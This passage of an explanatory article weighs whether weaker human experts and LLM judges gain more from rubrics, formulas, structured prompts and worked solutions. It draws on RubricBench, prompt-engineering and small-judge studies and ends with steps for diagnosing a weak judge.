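A second analysis in the same paper corrects for measurement error and similar problems. Its table shows a larger gain for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), but it may have the labels swapped, in which case both analyses favor novices. The table's uncorrected gains are 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, nearly the opposite of the main analysis. It also shows an uncorrected gain of 0.16 for experts on a set of miscellaneous tasks, though the only experts in that set were weather forecasters, who gained nothing in the main analysis.

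### Experts who overrule the formula

These figures apply only if the formula replaces the judge. In practice, an employer is more likely to show an expert the formula's result and let the expert overrule it.

Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 75 right. A novice who would get 55 right alone gains 20 by always following the formula. An expert who would get 65 right alone overrules the formula 20 times and is right eight times. The formula was right the other 12 times, so the expert finishes with 75 − 12 + 8 = 71. The expert gains only six and ends up less accurate than the novice.

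An expert who was right in 14 of the 20 cases would finish with 83 and beat them both. The expert breaks even by being right in ten, so an employer could use the written record of departures that Kuncel and colleagues recommend to check whether its expert does better or worse than that.

Novices could therefore gain more from a formula just because they are more willing to follow it, though that willingness would hurt them if the formula were bad.

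### Help that gets in the way

Research on teaching gives clearer evidence that the same help can benefit beginners and hinder people who know more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies of the effect, with almost 6,000 learners.

Learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with a lot of support than with a little. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in this group with a lot of support would outscore about 69% of those with little support. Learners who already knew a lot did better with less support.

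The usual explanation involves working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Detailed guidance saves a beginner from searching for the next step. Someone who already knows the step still has to read the guidance and fit it to their own method. According to Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, support that reduces the load on beginners' working memory can therefore stop helping, or do harm, as they learn more.

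"Expertise" here means knowledge of a particular kind of task rather than professional standing. A senior manager who has never hired an engineer may need as much guidance to hire one as a new recruit would.

These experiments also measured learning, which usually means how well people do later. Judges can consult a rubric while they work, so it could make an expert's verdicts more accurate even if the expert found it tedious and learned nothing from it. The effect is a reason to test detailed rubrics on experienced judges, but it doesn't show that experienced judges should work without them.

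The evidence on surgical checklists fits the popular claim better. The review on PSNet cited earlier found benefits mainly in poorly resourced hospitals. A checklist can help there if staff know the right steps but often miss them. If the hospital has run out of antibiotics, a checklist won't fix that, even though the hospital has a lot of room to improve.

### RubricBench, judge by judge

RubricBench, the collection of deliberately misleading answer pairs described earlier, allows a comparison of gains across seven model judges. The starting score is each judge's accuracy without a rubric. The last column shows the net share of a judge's original errors that human-written rubrics removed.

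| Judge | Starting score | Gain from its own rubric | Gain from a human-written rubric | Final score with human rubric | Errors removed by human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 19.0 | 46.1 | 84.9 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 73.4 | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 3.1 | 31.4 | 82.9 | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 4.4 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 68% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 1.6 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 66% |
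| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 2.4 | 27.3 | 84.2 | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 3.1 | 25.2 | 82.5 | 59% |

The two judges with the lowest starting scores gained the most from both kinds of rubric, which seems to strongly support the popular claim that weaker judges gain most.

With human-written rubrics, six of the seven judges finished within three points of each other, even though they had started up to 18.5 points apart. When judges all finish at about 84%, one that starts ten points lower has to gain about ten points more.

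GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest judges, is the exception. It had the second-largest gain in points but the smallest percentage reduction in errors, and it finished about nine points below the next-lowest judge. Even with human rubrics that listed what to check, it made mistakes in checking.

Chance can also exaggerate the gains of judges that start with low scores. A judge that was unlucky in its first test will tend to do better in the next, even if the developer changes nothing. On 1,147 pairs, chance typically moves a score near 40% by about 1.4 points, so it explains very little here. On 50 pairs, it would typically move the score by about seven points.

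#### Two low scores with different causes

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini started 1.4 points apart, but DeepSeek gained almost three times as much from its own rubrics. The results for each kind of request may explain this difference in gains.

| Requests | DeepSeek, no rubric | DeepSeek, own rubric | GPT-4o-mini, no rubric | GPT-4o-mini, own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 34.8 | 46.1 |
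| Instruction-following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Coding | 46.9 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Science | 56.0 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 44.8 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 35.0 |

About two thirds of DeepSeek's gain came from general chat, where it had picked the worse answer almost three times out of four. Guessing wouldn't produce that error rate, so DeepSeek must have been reacting to something that reliably goes with the worse answer.

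Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse answer looks better. A judge that relies on appearance will score below 50% on these pairs, though it might do well on ordinary ones, where longer answers may often be better.

DeepSeek's 38.8% is therefore a poor measure of its ability. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 61.2% accuracy, higher than any of the seven judges reached with its own rubrics. DeepSeek was fairly consistent but applied a bad criterion, and even a mediocre rubric gave it something else to judge by.

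On science questions, where DeepSeek's accuracy started above 50%, its own rubrics didn't help. Human-written rubrics raised its accuracy to 89.2%, so it could apply good scientific criteria but could not write them.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have had more than one problem. Its own rubrics helped a little everywhere, but on chat they helped much less than DeepSeek's did. With human-written rubrics, it performed much worse than the other judges.

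DeepSeek's gain also depends on how it wrote its rubrics. The 19.0 points came from a method called OpenRubric. With another method, TICK, DeepSeek gained 11.6 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 5.0, so DeepSeek still gained more, but by a much smaller margin.

#### People and Gemini with the same rubrics

The small check with human judges is a fairer comparison, because people and Gemini judged the same 100 pairs with the same two sets of rubrics.

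| Judge | Rubrics written by Gemini | Rubrics written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |
| People | 61% | 92% |

People judged better than Gemini with either set of rubrics. Better rubrics added 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini, so the weaker judge did not gain more. A two-point difference on 100 pairs is too small to be meaningful, but a much larger gain for Gemini would probably have shown up.

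Weaker judges did gain more in some of the other experiments described earlier. When Jeong and colleagues had judges assess each answer separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 18 points and GPT-4o gained almost nothing. Their answer pairs were also designed to mislead, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had started below 50%.

In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, applying fitted weights to a judge's separate verdicts added 4.8 points for the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models, 4.2 for the middle one and 2.5 for the largest. This is better evidence because the models belong to one family and all started well above 50%. But the judges didn't have to weigh the verdicts themselves, since a formula did that. When they were given only a rubric with the six criteria, the gains were 3.0, 1.4 and 2.5 points, with no clear trend with model size.

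### Structured prompts and newer models

If weaker judges gain most, the benefit of written criteria should shrink as models improve. Researchers have tested whether structured prompts in general help less as models improve, but they used mathematics and programming tasks rather than judging.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models grade-school math problems. One prompt just asked the model to think step by step. Another added strict rules, such as to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and not to apply outside common sense.

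The rules can prevent mistakes. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, so she needs 12 bags. Without the rules, GPT-4o reduced the guests to 12, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got nine bags. With the rules, it got the right answer.

| Model | Problems | No instructions | Step by step | Step by step with rules |
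|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan concludes that the rules helped the older models but held back GPT-5, which followed them too literally. The loss for GPT-5 is fairly convincing because it amounts to 31 problems out of 1,317. The benefit for GPT-4o is much less certain. With the rules, it got four more problems right and none newly wrong, but four changes would all go the same way about one time in eight even if the rules made no real difference.

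The results also don't show that the weakest model gained most. Compared with no instructions, the prompt with rules added seven points for GPT-4o-mini and nine for GPT-4o.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 195 programming tasks. It tested the effects of adding two examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining reasoning with examples of right and wrong explanations. The percentages show the average change in the number of tasks solved.

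| Model | Tasks solved with a plain prompt | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | −5.5% | −3.2% | −5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | +2.4% | −1.3% | +6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | +11.0% | +10.0% | +6.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 79 | +11.8% | −3.8% | +12.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 | +10.2% | −1.2% | +8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | +2.8% | −2.0% | +9.3% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2 had the lowest scores with a plain prompt. All three techniques helped Mistral-7B but hurt Qwen2. Like DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, these two models had similar starting scores but very different gains.

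How newer models compare with older ones also depends on the model family. Examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5-Turbo, as expected if newer models need less help. But the newer Qwen model benefited from examples that had made the older one worse, perhaps because a model needs some ability to use examples at all.

Most of these changes are small, since a 10% change means seven or eight tasks. All six models are now old. The results are a reason to retest a prompt whenever the model changes, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a current model will need.

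### Giving a weak judge expert information

A developer can also give the judge some of the knowledge it lacks, such as a worked solution, a set of rating guidelines or a description of an image. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls this privileged information, meaning that the judge gets it and the models being judged do not.

One study tested two Google models on the answer pairs in RewardBench, giving both written rating guidelines. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the smaller, cheaper model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is the stronger one.

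| Pairs | Flash alone | Flash with guidelines | Pro alone | Pro with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.1% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Hard chat | 63.5% | 77.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Safety | 87.7% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 94.7% |

The two judges gained about the same amount overall, 5.9 points for Flash and 6.3 for Pro. Flash gained more on the hard chat pairs, where it had started 17 points behind Pro. On safety, where the two started level and so had equal room to improve, Pro gained almost three times as much as Flash.

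Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the safety guidelines, based on 20 rated answers from each group of questions. Both judges were tested on the same groups, which may have made them look slightly better.

For a developer on a budget, the more useful comparison may be between Flash with guidelines and Pro without them, which were equally accurate. Guidelines are worth adding to a weaker judge, even if a stronger one would gain just as much from them, as long as adding them costs less than using the stronger model.

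Zhou and colleagues also had five models compare answers to Olympiad-level math problems, with and without a full solution written by a person. The solution raised every model's rank correlation with human experts' preferences. The correlation rose by 0.36 for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.28 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, 0.37, and was also the best judge when given the solution, with a correlation of 0.71.

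Zhou and colleagues conclude that lightweight models benefit especially, and the two smaller models did gain more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. This gives some support to the popular claim that weaker judges gain most, but Claude's result goes against it, and 136 comparisons are too few to rank most of these gains.

A rubric lists what to check, but a criterion such as "the proof is valid" is useless to a judge that cannot follow the proof. Adding a worked solution to the judge's prompt is a promising remedy, because comparing an answer with a solution is easier than solving the problem. Worked solutions are less useful for open-ended requests, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

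On questions about images, expert information made Gemini Pro less likely to be misled by length and formatting. But it barely changed how far the judge's errors matched a preference for its own answers, which measured 43% without the information and 45% with it.

### Small judges that are reliably wrong

Small models are attractive as judges because they are cheap and can run on a developer's own computer, so private data doesn't have to leave it. However, they can be extremely consistent without being accurate.

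In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The prompt had a rubric with five criteria, including correctness and clarity, and described what each range of scores meant. Each model scored every answer three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
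| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people | 23 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Disagreement among the people can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.97. That is remarkably high for nine people scoring answers independently and would be worth checking in another group.

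Running these judges more often and averaging their scores would help very little, since they already give nearly the same scores each time. Subtracting 23 points from LLaMA's scores would bring them closer to the human average, but it would leave the answers in the same order and the correlation at 0.28.

Tiwari did not test the judges without a rubric, so the rubric may have helped them somewhat, but it clearly did not make them good judges. The experiment can't show whether they needed more specific criteria or were unable to apply the ones they had.

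Agreement with stronger models does not rule out this problem. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how well two locally run judges agreed with commercial models and how well the commercial models agreed with each other. But no dental expert had graded the answers, and the researchers warn that judges can agree because they share a bias.

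### Finding out what a weak judge needs

To work out why a judge is weak, a developer can use a set of old cases for which experts have written the criteria, scored each case on every criterion and given a final verdict. About a hundred cases should be enough to reveal large differences.

1. Run the judge twice on the same cases without a rubric. If its verdicts often change, inconsistency is part of the problem, and averaging several runs may help.
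2. Give it the experts' criteria. If accuracy jumps, the judge can apply good criteria but was not using them. Then let it write its own rubric, to see whether it needs the experts' help or only a reminder to think about criteria.
3. Compare its score on each criterion with the experts' scores. Frequent mistakes mean that it can't apply the criteria, so it needs worked solutions, examples or a replacement.
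4. Combine its scores with a formula. If the formula beats the judge's own verdict, the judge was weighing the criteria badly.

The same test works for people, except that someone who remembers a case from the first round may just repeat their earlier verdict. To prevent this, an employer can leave a few weeks between rounds or use different but similar cases in each round.

A strong judge should go through the same steps. If it does worse with the rubric than without it, as GPT-5 did with Khan's rules, the developer can remove the criteria one at a time to find which ones make its judgments worse.
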